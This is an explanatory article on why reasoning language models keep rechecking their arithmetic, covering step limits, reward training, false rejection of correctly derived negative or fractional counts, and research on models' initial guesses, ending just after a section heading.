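# Self-verification loops in language-model arithmetic

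## How language models check their own arithmetic

Self-verification in a language model means writing a test of a result after stating it. After working through a sum or a word problem, the model adds the column again, puts the number back into the question, or considers whether such a number is possible. Usually the test confirms the result and the model gives its answer. In a self-verification loop, the model keeps testing, often because the test keeps failing, until something outside the model stops it. Some of these loops start even when the original working contains no mistake.

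### Tokens, traces and the step limit

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text the model uses to compute the next step. This process includes no separate calculator. When a model writes that 94 − 70 = 24, it generates the "24" in the same way as the words around it. If it then writes "let me check", it generates the check in that way too.

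A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working-out, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1-Zero, in which one pair of markers encloses the trace and a second pair encloses the answer that follows. The model has to generate the marker that closes the trace, just as it generates the rest of its text. Until it does, a correct number in the trace does not count as its answer, even if the number appears many times.

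The model may never produce the marker, so whoever runs it sets a step limit, which caps the number of tokens or, where a program calls the model repeatedly, the number of turns or checks. OpenAI warns developers in its guide to reasoning models that a response that hits the cap comes back with the status "incomplete". This can happen before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the hidden reasoning. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

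*Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), a study of ways to shorten reasoning, counts a response as wrong if it reaches the token limit without a final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, between 78 and 100 per cent of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished. This scoring doesn't distinguish a model that never found the right number from one that had found it and was still checking.

### Thirty-five heads and ninety-four legs

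A farmyard holds only chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many of each are there? With r rabbits and c chickens, the two conditions are

r + c = 35
4r + 2c = 94

A model might be asked how many chickens and rabbits there are if the animals have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. If all 35 were chickens, they would have 70 legs, which is 24 too few. Swapping a chicken for a rabbit adds two legs, so there must be 12 rabbits and 23 chickens. The model can then check that these numbers give the right totals, since 12 + 23 = 35 heads and 48 + 46 = 94 legs. A model that writes this much and then stops has checked its answer well, with little computation.

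That check was a substitution. The model could also have recomputed the answer by repeating its steps: twice 35 is 70, 94 less 70 is 24, half of 24 is 12. Recomputing catches arithmetic slips. Substitution usually catches those too, along with wrong steps between the equations and the answer, because these errors normally make one of the totals wrong. Neither check helps much if the equations are wrong. If the model used three legs per rabbit, it would get 24 rabbits and 11 chickens, and substituting those numbers into its equations would still give 94 legs.

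A plausibility check tests whether a value could be true of the world, regardless of how the model got it. An answer of 12 rabbits and 23 chickens passes because both counts are non-negative whole numbers. An answer of 13 rabbits and 22 chickens would also pass, even though they have 96 legs instead of 94. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the arithmetic is right.

Recomputing a result, substituting it back into the problem and asking whether it is plausible are all rechecks, which test a stated result without changing the method. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish rechecking from "rethinking", where the model revises its assumptions, drops its plan or tries another approach. Solving the puzzle by counting pairs of legs (47 pairs, less one pair for each of the 35 heads, leaves 12 rabbits) would be rethinking, even though it gives the same answer.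 The researchers had GPT-5 classify the reflective steps in traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rechecks made up about 40 to 58 per cent of these steps, with larger shares on easier problem sets, and the great majority of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

### Checking inside a trace and checking by a second call

A reasoning model can check its own work without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the trace that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a primary-school question, which asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches 3 within a few paragraphs. It then returns to the words "half that much" three times, once to test whether they might mean half of the total, and gets 3 each time. The researchers call this repeated reconsideration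 "rumination". In this example, the model still stops and gives the right answer.

Models also check intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped the structure of 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation, and counted an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace and 6.1 of final answers. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled every sentence that 15 models wrote on 100 mathematics problems to measure how much of the text was verification. It made up roughly 9 to 12 per cent of tokens for reasoning models and 3 to 5 per cent for ordinary models. Reasoning models also write far more, so the gap in token counts is much wider, with about 940 tokens of verification per problem for DeepSeek-R1 and 33 for GPT-4o. The share of verification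 grows towards the end of the trace.

The other arrangement is a prompted loop. A program sends the model a problem, then sends back the problem and the model's attempt with a request to judge or repair the attempt. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the model in self-correction as acting as its own judge. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) gives the wording of three such requests. One asks for a check of every operation and assumption. Another asks for the earliest concrete error and a recomputation from that point. The most elaborate asks for at least two checks designed for the particular answer, such as substituting it back, checking units or bounds, or solving the problem by an independent route. It tells the model to keep the answer if all the checks pass and otherwise to repair it. It doesn't cover the case where an answer fails a bounds check because the question itself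 is flawed.

The two arrangements also differ in what ends the checking. Inside a trace, the model's own next-token probabilities determine when it stops. *ThinkBrake* (2025), which proposes a way of stopping earlier, describes the ordinary case, in which the working-out ends when the closing marker is the most probable next token. No separate component determines whether there have been enough checks.

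Software can force a model to end its working-out or to continue it. The procedure in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) counts the tokens of the working-out and, once they reach a budget, sets the score of every token except the closing marker to minus infinity, so the model must produce the marker next. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes the opposite intervention, in which the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to produce it. Forcing the marker, unlike simply cutting off the output, lets the model write an answer from the working-out it has so far.

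In a prompted loop, the surrounding program contains the stopping rule. The controller in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) collects verdicts on an answer until they meet a threshold for acceptance, or until the remaining budget can no longer change the decision. If the budget runs out first, the controller rejects the answer or abstains. A simpler program that asks again until the model approves, with no limit on the number of rounds, could run forever on an answer that the model keeps rejecting.

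Models do not always stop reasoning when the decision is left to their own probabilities. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the reasoning versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, never produced the closing marker on a noticeable fraction of prompts and filled all the available space with reasoning. Without a cap, their benchmark scores were near zero, so the evaluators imposed one of 32,000 tokens, a figure they call arbitrary. Larger models of the same families stopped much more reliably. The problem also occurs on simple tasks. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a string. Of 77 models they ran both with and without reasoning, sixteen used up their whole output allowance when reasoning was on.

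### How training on final answers multiplies rechecks

Much of this checking is a product of reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a question several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the text of the better ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the paper by Guo and colleagues, gives the particulars for R1-Zero. There were 16 attempts per question, each at most 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the format, and for nothing else. The training procedure then compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of its group:

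Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring format, a right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, including any rechecks. A recheck that catches a slip can therefore raise an attempt's score from −0.58 to about +1.73. Length isn't penalized, so a recheck that only confirms earlier work doesn't lower the score as long as the attempt finishes under the cap.

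During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the finished model, R1, still reasons longer than necessary on some simple questions.

Self-checking was present before reward training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) put 500 mathematics questions to R1-Zero's base model and found phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" in its answers. R1-Zero reflected more often, though not necessarily with higher accuracy. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reach a similar view by intervening inside the network. They triggered a handful of reasoning operations in base models, such as verifying an intermediate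 result, at the moments when the trained model would have used them. This recovered about 76 per cent of the performance gap for models trained by reward, but only 11 per cent for models trained to imitate another model's traces. This evidence suggests that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has.

How much rechecking increases depends on how the model is trained. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained small models on multiplication and made checking optional. Training with rewards made real checks more frequent when sampling was exploratory, meaning that less probable tokens were chosen more often, but real checks stayed rare otherwise.

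*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often many open models write "wait" over the course of training. This is only a rough measure of checking, since a model can check without writing the word. In 17 of 18 reward-training runs on models that lacked the word, it stayed almost absent, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. When models had already learned the word from earlier training data, two published recipes made it much more common. One raised OLMo-3's rate from 4.6 to 17.1 occurrences per thousand tokens on grade-school problems, although another recipe applied to the same starting model produced no such rise. The paper also tests what triggers the word by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. After training, "wait" followed 73.7 per cent of the faulty solutions, up from 47.1, and 25.4 per cent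 of the faultless ones, up from 19.9, so the model had become better at detecting errors but also somewhat more likely to raise false alarms.

### When the working is right and the value is impossible

With one number changed, the farmyard puzzle has 35 heads and 144 legs. The same steps now give (144 − 70) ÷ 2 = 37 rabbits and 35 − 37 = −2 chickens. The derivation is sound because the result follows from the problem as stated. Recomputing gives the same numbers, and substituting them back gives both totals, 37 − 2 = 35 heads and 148 − 4 = 144 legs. Only the plausibility check fails, because there cannot be −2 chickens.

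A self-verification loop can start when a model correctly derives an implausible value, such as a negative or fractional count. When the model rechecks its work, it treats the implausibility as proof of a slip and rejects the correctly derived result, which is a false rejection. If the value is −2, the model finds no slip when it recomputes, so it gets −2 again and rejects it again. This continues until the run hits the step limit, leaving a trace with −2 written many times and no final answer. No study so far appears to have isolated these loops, and most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as problems with missing or contradictory conditions.

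## What a negative or fractional count shows about an answer

An implausible quantity is a value that the thing being measured or counted cannot have, such as −2 chickens or 3.5 people. Whether a number is implausible depends on what it stands for, since −2 is an ordinary temperature. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026), which has a model write down the limits on an answer before solving the problem, states the usual rule for counts exactly. For example, a count of positive integers below 1,000 must be a non-negative integer no greater than 999. A count can therefore be implausible if it is too large, as well as if it is negative or fractional.

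A model that reaches an implausible quantity may have slipped in the calculation, misread the problem, worked correctly on an ill-posed problem, or applied a plausibility rule that doesn't fit the question. All four can happen with the puzzle about 35 heads and 94 legs:

- A model that writes 94 − 70 = 25 gets 12.5 rabbits because of a slip.
- A model that swaps the totals, and so works with 94 heads and 35 legs, gets −76.5 rabbits. Its arithmetic is right, but it has misread the problem.
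- The version with 144 legs, which correctly gives −2 chickens, is ill-posed, meaning that it has no proper answer.
- If the 12 rabbits live in 5 hutches and the question asks for the average per hutch, the answer is 2.4. This looks wrong only to a model that applies the rule for counts to an average.

The remedies also differ. The model should recalculate after a slip and reread the problem after a misreading. If the problem is ill-posed, the model should report that, and if the rule doesn't apply, it should keep the value.

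### Slips and misreadings

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied slips in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In their main example, the open model Qwen-2.5-72B calculates a determinant, a number computed through a long chain of products and sums. One wrong minus sign changes the answer from 83, which is correct, to 323. A plausibility check wouldn't catch this error because a determinant can be any number.

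Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated slips from faulty reasoning by having GPT-4o translate the working behind each wrong answer into a computer program. If the program gave the right answer, the model had reasoned correctly but had made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying a number, such as writing 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. If the program also gave a wrong answer, the researchers classified the error as logical. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

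A model solving a problem doesn't have the known solution, but it can still correct slips by redoing the arithmetic with a calculator. Like any recomputation from the same equations, this won't correct a misreading of the problem.

### Ten heads and forty-four legs

A smaller flock makes the ill-posed case easier to follow. Suppose a farmyard of chickens and rabbits has 10 heads and 44 legs:

r + c = 10
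4r + 2c = 44

Suppose a problem describes 10 animals, all chickens or rabbits, with 44 legs in total. Ten chickens would have 20 legs, which is 24 too few, so there must be 12 rabbits and −2 chickens. These counts match both totals, since 12 − 2 = 10 and 48 − 4 = 44. The derivation is sound, but the problem describes an impossible situation, because ten animals with at most four legs each have at most 40 legs.

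The same working covers every version of the puzzle. With H heads and L legs,

r = (L − 2H) / 2
c = (4H − L) / 2

Neither count is negative when L is between 2H and 4H, and both are whole numbers when L is even. Ten heads therefore allow any even number of legs from 20 to 40. With 33 legs the equations give 6.5 rabbits and 3.5 chickens, and with 44 they give −2 chickens.

A model is right to reject −2 as a count of chickens, but rejecting the arithmetic that led to it is a false rejection. The two are easy to confuse. The arithmetic shows that any flock with 10 heads and 44 legs would have −2 chickens, which is impossible, so no such flock exists. This proof by contradiction works only if the arithmetic is sound, so a model that rejects the arithmetic also loses its proof that the problem is faulty.

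Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, describe a run very similar to this example. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes explanations together with short programs that a Python interpreter runs. The problem came from GSM-Hard, a version of the grade-school test GSM8K with much larger numbers. Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 animals, all chickens or cows, with 70 legs in total, and the question is how many are chickens. The model set up the right equations, and the program returned 6,032,417 chickens and −3,016,191 cows. The model then wrote that a number of animals cannot be negative, so its equation for the legs was wrong. It kept verifying until it reached the maximum number of steps, and its final answer was "None".

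Python had solved the equations, so an arithmetic error was very unlikely. The model's mistake was to reject a correct equation. This is a single run, which the researchers chose to show that the test is unfair, so it doesn't indicate how often such loops occur.

The reference answer to the same problem is 6,032,417 chickens, about twice the number of animals on the farm. Another model, ToRA, reached this answer by making two errors that cancelled out. It left a term out of its equation, got −6,032,417, and then dropped the minus sign.

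### Fractions and minus signs that are not mistakes

If 100 people travel in buses that seat 30, then 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.33, which isn't a possible number of buses. The division is correct and the question makes sense, but the model still has to round up to 4 because the question asks for the smallest whole number of buses that can seat everyone.

People often miss this last step. *Is it time for a science counterpart of the Benezet-Berman mathematics teaching* describes a question from an American national test in which students had to work out how many 36-seat army buses a group of soldiers needed. Seventy per cent of the students did the division correctly, but only 23 per cent gave the right answer, 32. Another 29 per cent answered "31 remainder 12".

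Language models sometimes make the opposite mistake and round when they shouldn't. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem with 4,422 students and buses that seat 6. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then noted that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738, even though 737 is already a whole number. It made this error 20 per cent of the time on similar problems whose answers were prime numbers.

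*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-4 works out that a baker has enough flour for 2.5 dozen cookies. It rounds this down to 2 dozen, reasoning that half a dozen is impossible, and answers 24 instead of 30. Only the number of cookies has to be whole. A case from Liao and colleagues is less clear. Their model calculated that someone must work 377,712.375 hours to afford a purchase, and rounded up to 377,713. The reference answer keeps the fraction. Either answer is defensible, depending on whether the employer pays for part of an hour.

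Averages and debts are further exceptions. An average household can have 2.4 people because an average isn't a count. If a farmer owns 5 sheep and owes a neighbour 7, a balance of −2 sheep is a sensible answer, though it would be impossible if the question asked how many sheep were in the field. The definition of an implausible quantity still works here as long as the model applies it to what the question asks for, rather than to the noun next to the number.

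A value can also pass the check and still be wrong for the real situation. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, discuss a school problem about how many 1-metre planks can be cut from four 2.5-metre planks. Dividing the total length gives 10, a positive whole number, but each plank yields only two pieces, so the answer is 8. Ten would be right if the problem asked how many 1-litre bottles could be filled from four 2.5-litre containers of water.

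### How much a recheck tells the model

How strongly an impossible value points to a slip depends on how common slips and ill-posed problems are. In a hypothetical example, a model slips on 5 per cent of problems, and 20 per cent of those slips produce an impossible value. Another 1 per cent of problems are ill-posed in a way that always produces one. For now, the example ignores misreadings and unsuitable rules.

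Out of 10,000 problems, the model slips on 500, and 100 of these slips give impossible values. Another 100 problems are ill-posed, and all of them give impossible values. An impossible value is therefore equally likely to come from a slip or an ill-posed problem.

The model now recomputes the answer and gets the same value. If the problem is ill-posed, correct working will always give that value again. If the model slipped the first time, suppose it would make the same slip again 10 per cent of the time. The matching result is then consistent with all 100 ill-posed problems but only 10 of the slips, so the probability that the problem is ill-posed rises to 100/110, or 91 per cent. A second matching recheck leaves only 1 of the slips and raises the probability to 99 per cent. If s is the chance that a slip recurs, then after n matching rechecks

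P(ill-posed) = 1 / (1 + sⁿ)

Each time a recalculation gives −2 again, an arithmetic slip becomes less likely, so a model is wrong to treat the repeated result as further evidence of one.

This works only if each recheck is a fresh calculation. If the model copies its first working, any slip recurs every time, so s = 1 and rechecking adds no information. Partial copying falls in between, as the table shows for a slip that recurs half the time. Some copying is likely, because the earlier working is still in the model's context when it writes the recheck.

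| Chance that a slip recurs | P(ill-posed) before any recheck | After one matching recheck | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 100% (pure copying) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Misreadings of the question make recomputing even less useful. Suppose they cause another 100 impossible values among the 10,000 problems. Recomputing from the same equations gives the same value in all 100 cases, so even after two matching rechecks, the probability that the problem is ill-posed is just under 50 per cent. Rereading the question would help more, as would an argument that doesn't use the equations, such as that ten four-legged animals have only 40 legs.

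The 1 per cent figure is within the range researchers have found for faulty problems of all kinds, though their counts vary with what they looked for. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions as badly written, and 27 of 300 from SVAMP, another set of school word problems. Strohmaier and colleagues judged 9 of 100 SVAMP problems to be nonsensical, but none of 100 from GSM8K. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong reference answers among 1,000 questions from GSM8K.

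Many faulty problems, however, don't produce impossible values. In one that Vendrow and colleagues removed, the number of cow stalls is ten in one sentence and twenty in the next, and the task is to find how many cows are in eight of them. The answer is 192 or 176, depending on which number the model uses, and both look reasonable. In an old trick question, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the solver has to give the captain's age. Adding the animals gives 36, which is a plausible age for a captain.

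Problems that force an impossible value may therefore make up much less than 1 per cent of published tests. If 1 problem in 10,000 were of this kind, an impossible value would come from a slip about 99 per cent of the time. If each recheck had a 10 per cent chance of repeating a slip, two matching rechecks would make a slip and an ill-posed problem about equally likely, and a third would make an ill-posed problem 91 per cent likely. On a test with so few ill-posed problems, a model is right to suspect a slip at first, but not after several fresh calculations have agreed.

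### Why arithmetic tests rarely have impossible answers

People who write arithmetic tests keep such problems out. Shrestha and colleagues built GSM-Ranges, a tool that puts new numbers, some in the millions, into GSM8K questions. They excluded questions whose solutions involve division or non-integer values, because new numbers could produce requests such as dividing 5 people evenly between 2 rooms. They also made sure that no final or intermediate value was negative, to avoid problems in which a shop sells −7 items or someone eats 10 apples out of 3.

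Other datasets have similar filters. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes GSM8K answers as positive integers, and its procedure for generating new problems adjusts the numbers until the answers are positive integers too. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), which studies bare arithmetic, limits its subtraction problems to those with positive results.

GSM-Hard changed the numbers without this protection. In one of its problems, three friends catch a total of 780,786 Pokémon, and the conditions give one friend 347,012⅓ of them. The reference answer is still 147, which was correct for the original, smaller total. Liao and colleagues advise against using the dataset until someone fixes it. Their model scored 50 per cent on it, while ToRA scored 56 per cent. They attribute their model's lower score to its not giving illogical answers.

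Training data can also have filters. *DAPO* (2025) describes a set of 17,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, all with integer answers so that a program can mark them easily. This filter removes fractions but not necessarily negative numbers. The reward scheme for GSM8K in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer and half a point for any integer answer, even a wrong one, so a model that replies that the problem has no answer gets neither reward.

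After training on such material, a model might learn to treat any answer other than a positive whole number as suspect. This inference is plausible, but these studies did not test it. Strohmaier and colleagues make the related argument that models are trained mostly on problems with one definite answer and on very few where it is useful to question the problem.

*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest experimental evidence. It tested simple subtraction in eight base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Several were almost perfect when the result was positive but scored below 5 per cent when it was negative, often because they left out the minus sign. OLMo-2-13B got 3.7 per cent of the negative results right, or 95.6 per cent if the sign is ignored. The researchers examined the internal activity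 of three models and could tell from it almost perfectly whether the result should be negative, so the information was there but didn't reach the output. This fits a learned preference for positive answers. The problem mostly disappeared after instruction training, when OLMo-2-13B scored 99.5 per cent.

Other results are evidence against a general preference for positive values. In the sign errors Agarwal and colleagues collected from five models, a wrong minus was about twice as common as a wrong plus (1,037 cases against 491). In Qwen-2.5-72B, two late layers pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model then wrote. These signs came from determinants and calculus, where a minus is part of the procedure, rather than from counting problems. Both studies also looked at which sign a model writes, not at whether it rejects a negative count it has already derived.

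## Why a model rejects an answer it has derived correctly

A false rejection occurs when a model rechecks a correctly derived answer, such as −2 chickens, and rejects it. This differs from a recheck that corrects a real error or only repeats an earlier answer.

### Useful doubt and harmless repetition

Most rechecks do not change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, comparing each possible answer in a trace with the one before it. More than 90 per cent of the rechecks left the answer as it was, and mostly less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Apart from using extra tokens, this kind of repetition is harmless. *Superficial Reflection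 or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after a first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format.

Counting changes of answer misses a false rejection when the model returns to the same answer. For example, a model may derive −2, call it impossible, start again and get −2, which looks like a confirmation. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "answer drift" for traces that contain the right answer at some point but end with a wrong one. The paper also counts phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right" in 960 traces that a small model wrote on AIME problems. Incorrect traces contained moderately more of these phrases than correct traces of similar length. The phrases could accompany real errors as well as false rejections, so the count alone can't separate the two.

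Doubt can lead a model to correct a wrong answer or to abandon a right one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models attempted mathematics problems twice, with a cue to reconsider the second time. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. Nearly a third of these changes were for the worse. Some of the changes would have happened without the cue, because a model's output varies from run to run. Models also reject correct answers in prompted loops, as when GPT-5.1 drops them after simple questioning in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026).

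### The first-guess account

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of why models keep doubting correct results. It proposes that a model forms a rough guess at the answer as soon as it has processed the question, before any working. If the working leads to a different answer, the model is more likely to keep rechecking. The paper calls the guess an internal bias, since the model may never write it down.

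In one example, DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter R in "strawberry". It spells the word out and finds an R in the third, eighth and ninth positions, which makes three. It then writes, "But I thought strawberry has two Rs", and spells the word again. It suggests that it added a letter by mistake, and that the word sounds as if it has two Rs. Each time it counts carefully it gets three, and it eventually gives that as its answer. When researchers made the model answer without reasoning, it guessed two.

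To obtain such guesses, the researchers fill in the model's reasoning section with a sentence such as "I will answer directly". They then add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "The answer is:", so the model has to continue with an answer. They use four versions of this text and sample 16 answers with each, giving 64 guesses per question. If the answers are numbers, they discard any guess that is orders of magnitude away from the most common one.

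They then measure how far the guesses deviate from a, the answer the model gives after full reasoning. For numerical answers, the deviation D is the average distance between a and the guesses g₁ to g₆₄:

D = (|g₁ − a| + |g₂ − a| + … + |g₆₄ − a|) / 64

Suppose 48 of the guesses for "strawberry" are 2, the other 16 are 3, and the reasoned answer is 3. The deviation D is then 48/64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, D is the share of guesses that differ from the reasoned answer.

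Dang and colleagues split each question set into a low-deviation half and a high-deviation half, and compared response lengths. The table shows how much longer the responses were in the high-deviation half. QwQ-32B is an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Problem set | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
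|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, Chinese prompts | 32.1% | 21.0% | 30.1% |
| Letter counting, English prompts | 17.4% | 14.6% | 20.9% |
| KnowLogic (logic questions) | 42.1% | 25.9% | 21.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.6% | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.2% | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The increase was 21 to 43 per cent on every set except letter counting in English, where it was 15 to 21 per cent. The AIME results are weak evidence on their own because each half contains only 15 problems and response lengths vary widely. As a result, DeepSeek-R1's gap of about 1,800 tokens on AIME 2024 is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2,300. The letter-counting set has 10,000 words, so chance is a much less likely explanation there.

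### Do harder questions simply take longer?

A hard question could produce both a poor guess and a long trace, even if the guess had no effect on the trace. Some evidence links doubt to difficulty. In *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) had one model label the traces of another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, as self-doubt if they were unnecessarily long and repeatedly verified information that was already correct. The label applied to 5.9 per cent of traces on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 62 per cent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. But it applied to 13.5 per cent on GSM8K-Zero, whose questions have very easy answers, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. These figures are not rates of false rejection, because the label also covers harmless repetition.

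Peng and colleagues suggest instead that models defer too much to the user and are reluctant to challenge a question. They tried a prompt that told the model to check first whether any necessary information was missing and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. Self-doubt fell to 38.2 per cent on MATH-500 but rose to 17.2 per cent on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the early check caused the rise. The prompt also asked for brevity, so the fall on MATH-500 doesn't show that deference caused the self-doubt.

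Kang and colleagues counted how often models returned to a possible answer within a trace and found the opposite relation to difficulty. Models did this more on easier problem sets. On harder sets, they took longer to reach a first answer and then rechecked it less. The two results may be compatible, because long traces contain more intermediate steps, and repeated checks of those steps can count as self-doubt.

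Dang and colleagues respond to the objection that high-deviation questions are harder by measuring how many tokens a model writes before it first reaches an answer. Harder questions should take more tokens to reach that point. In most of their comparisons, the count was about the same across the groups, and the extra text came after the first answer. One exception was DeepSeek-R1 on KnowLogic, where the model reached a first answer in fewer tokens on the questions with the lowest deviation, which may have been easier.

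Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however, since a question can be quick to answer and easy to get wrong. In the control runs of a later experiment by Dang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right on 89.5 per cent of the words with the lowest deviation but only 67.0 per cent of those with the highest. So the high-deviation words were harder for the model in at least one sense, even if it reached a first answer just as quickly.

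### Changing the guess and removing the question

The experiment that produced those figures also answers the objection better, because it changes the guess while keeping the question the same. The researchers took 500 low-deviation and 500 high-deviation words from the Chinese letter-counting set. For each word, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 50 rephrasings of a statement about its letter count, then tested the model on that word. In the control runs, the statements were about other words.

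False statements about the low-deviation words lengthened the average response by 28 per cent, from 355.5 to 454.9 tokens, and reduced accuracy from 89.5 to 83.4 per cent. True statements about the high-deviation words shortened the average response by 31 per cent, from 600.8 to 412.1 tokens, and raised accuracy from 67.0 to 76.6 per cent. These results are good evidence that a wrong guess causes extra checking, at least for one model counting letters, but they don't show how large the effect is in longer calculations.

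In another experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the model's context as soon as the trace first reached an answer. The model then had only its own working to go on. They measured the saving as a share of the text that would normally follow the first answer:

r = (original length − length without the question) / (original length − position of first answer)

On AIME 2024, responses averaged 10,796 tokens with the question and 7,706 without it, and the first answer came at about token 5,023. The difference of 3,090 tokens was 53.5 per cent of the 5,773 tokens after the first answer. Across five problem sets, this saving ranged from 31.1 to 53.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on three other sets, largely because some runs that had been stuck in repetition now finished.

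The shorter traces fit the first-guess account, but deleting the question removes both a source of wrong guesses and the text the model would reread. That would also prevent useful checks, such as one that could reveal a misread number or an impossible set of conditions.

### Where the guess acts, and how long it lasts

Dang and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism a model uses to weight earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the middle-to-later layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to write a word such as "wait". A small network trained on the model's internal activity at the question could predict the model's most common guess with 85 per cent accuracy. At later points of reflection, the accuracy was still above 72 per cent. The researchers infer that looking back at the question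 reactivates the guess. The attention pattern alone doesn't establish this, because the model would also have to attend to the question to check an answer against it.

Evidence also suggests that the guess fades. The researchers took 100 questions where the usual guess was 2 but the model reached the correct answer, 3. They interrupted the trace after each sentence and made the model answer. On average, the guess no longer had a visible effect after one sentence, typically the one that spelled out the word. It faded more gradually in a subset where the guess was strong. The rise in attention to the question also shrank with successive reflections. A guess that weakens like this can explain a few unnecessary rechecks more easily than thousands of tokens of them.

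In some runs, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B never recovered and repeated exactly the same content until it hit the limit. These textual loops occurred in 6.6 per cent of high-deviation cases on the Chinese letter-counting set and 2.8 per cent of low-deviation cases. Unfinished runs have no final answer, so for this comparison the researchers measured the deviation from the last number in the output. They suggest that early reflection makes further reflection more likely until the text repeats, but the difference in rates is only a correlation.

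Models can also stick with a wrong first guess. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that full reasoning often reproduces a model's initial wrong answer, in which case no conflict between the two answers prolongs the trace. *TuringSpace* (2026) describes a related problem in newer models, based on 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. When a model worked out the correct solution, it usually returned to its first, wrong belief. These are false rejections, but visual puzzles are very different from arithmetic, and the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how common false rejections are.

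### Correct working does not guarantee acceptance

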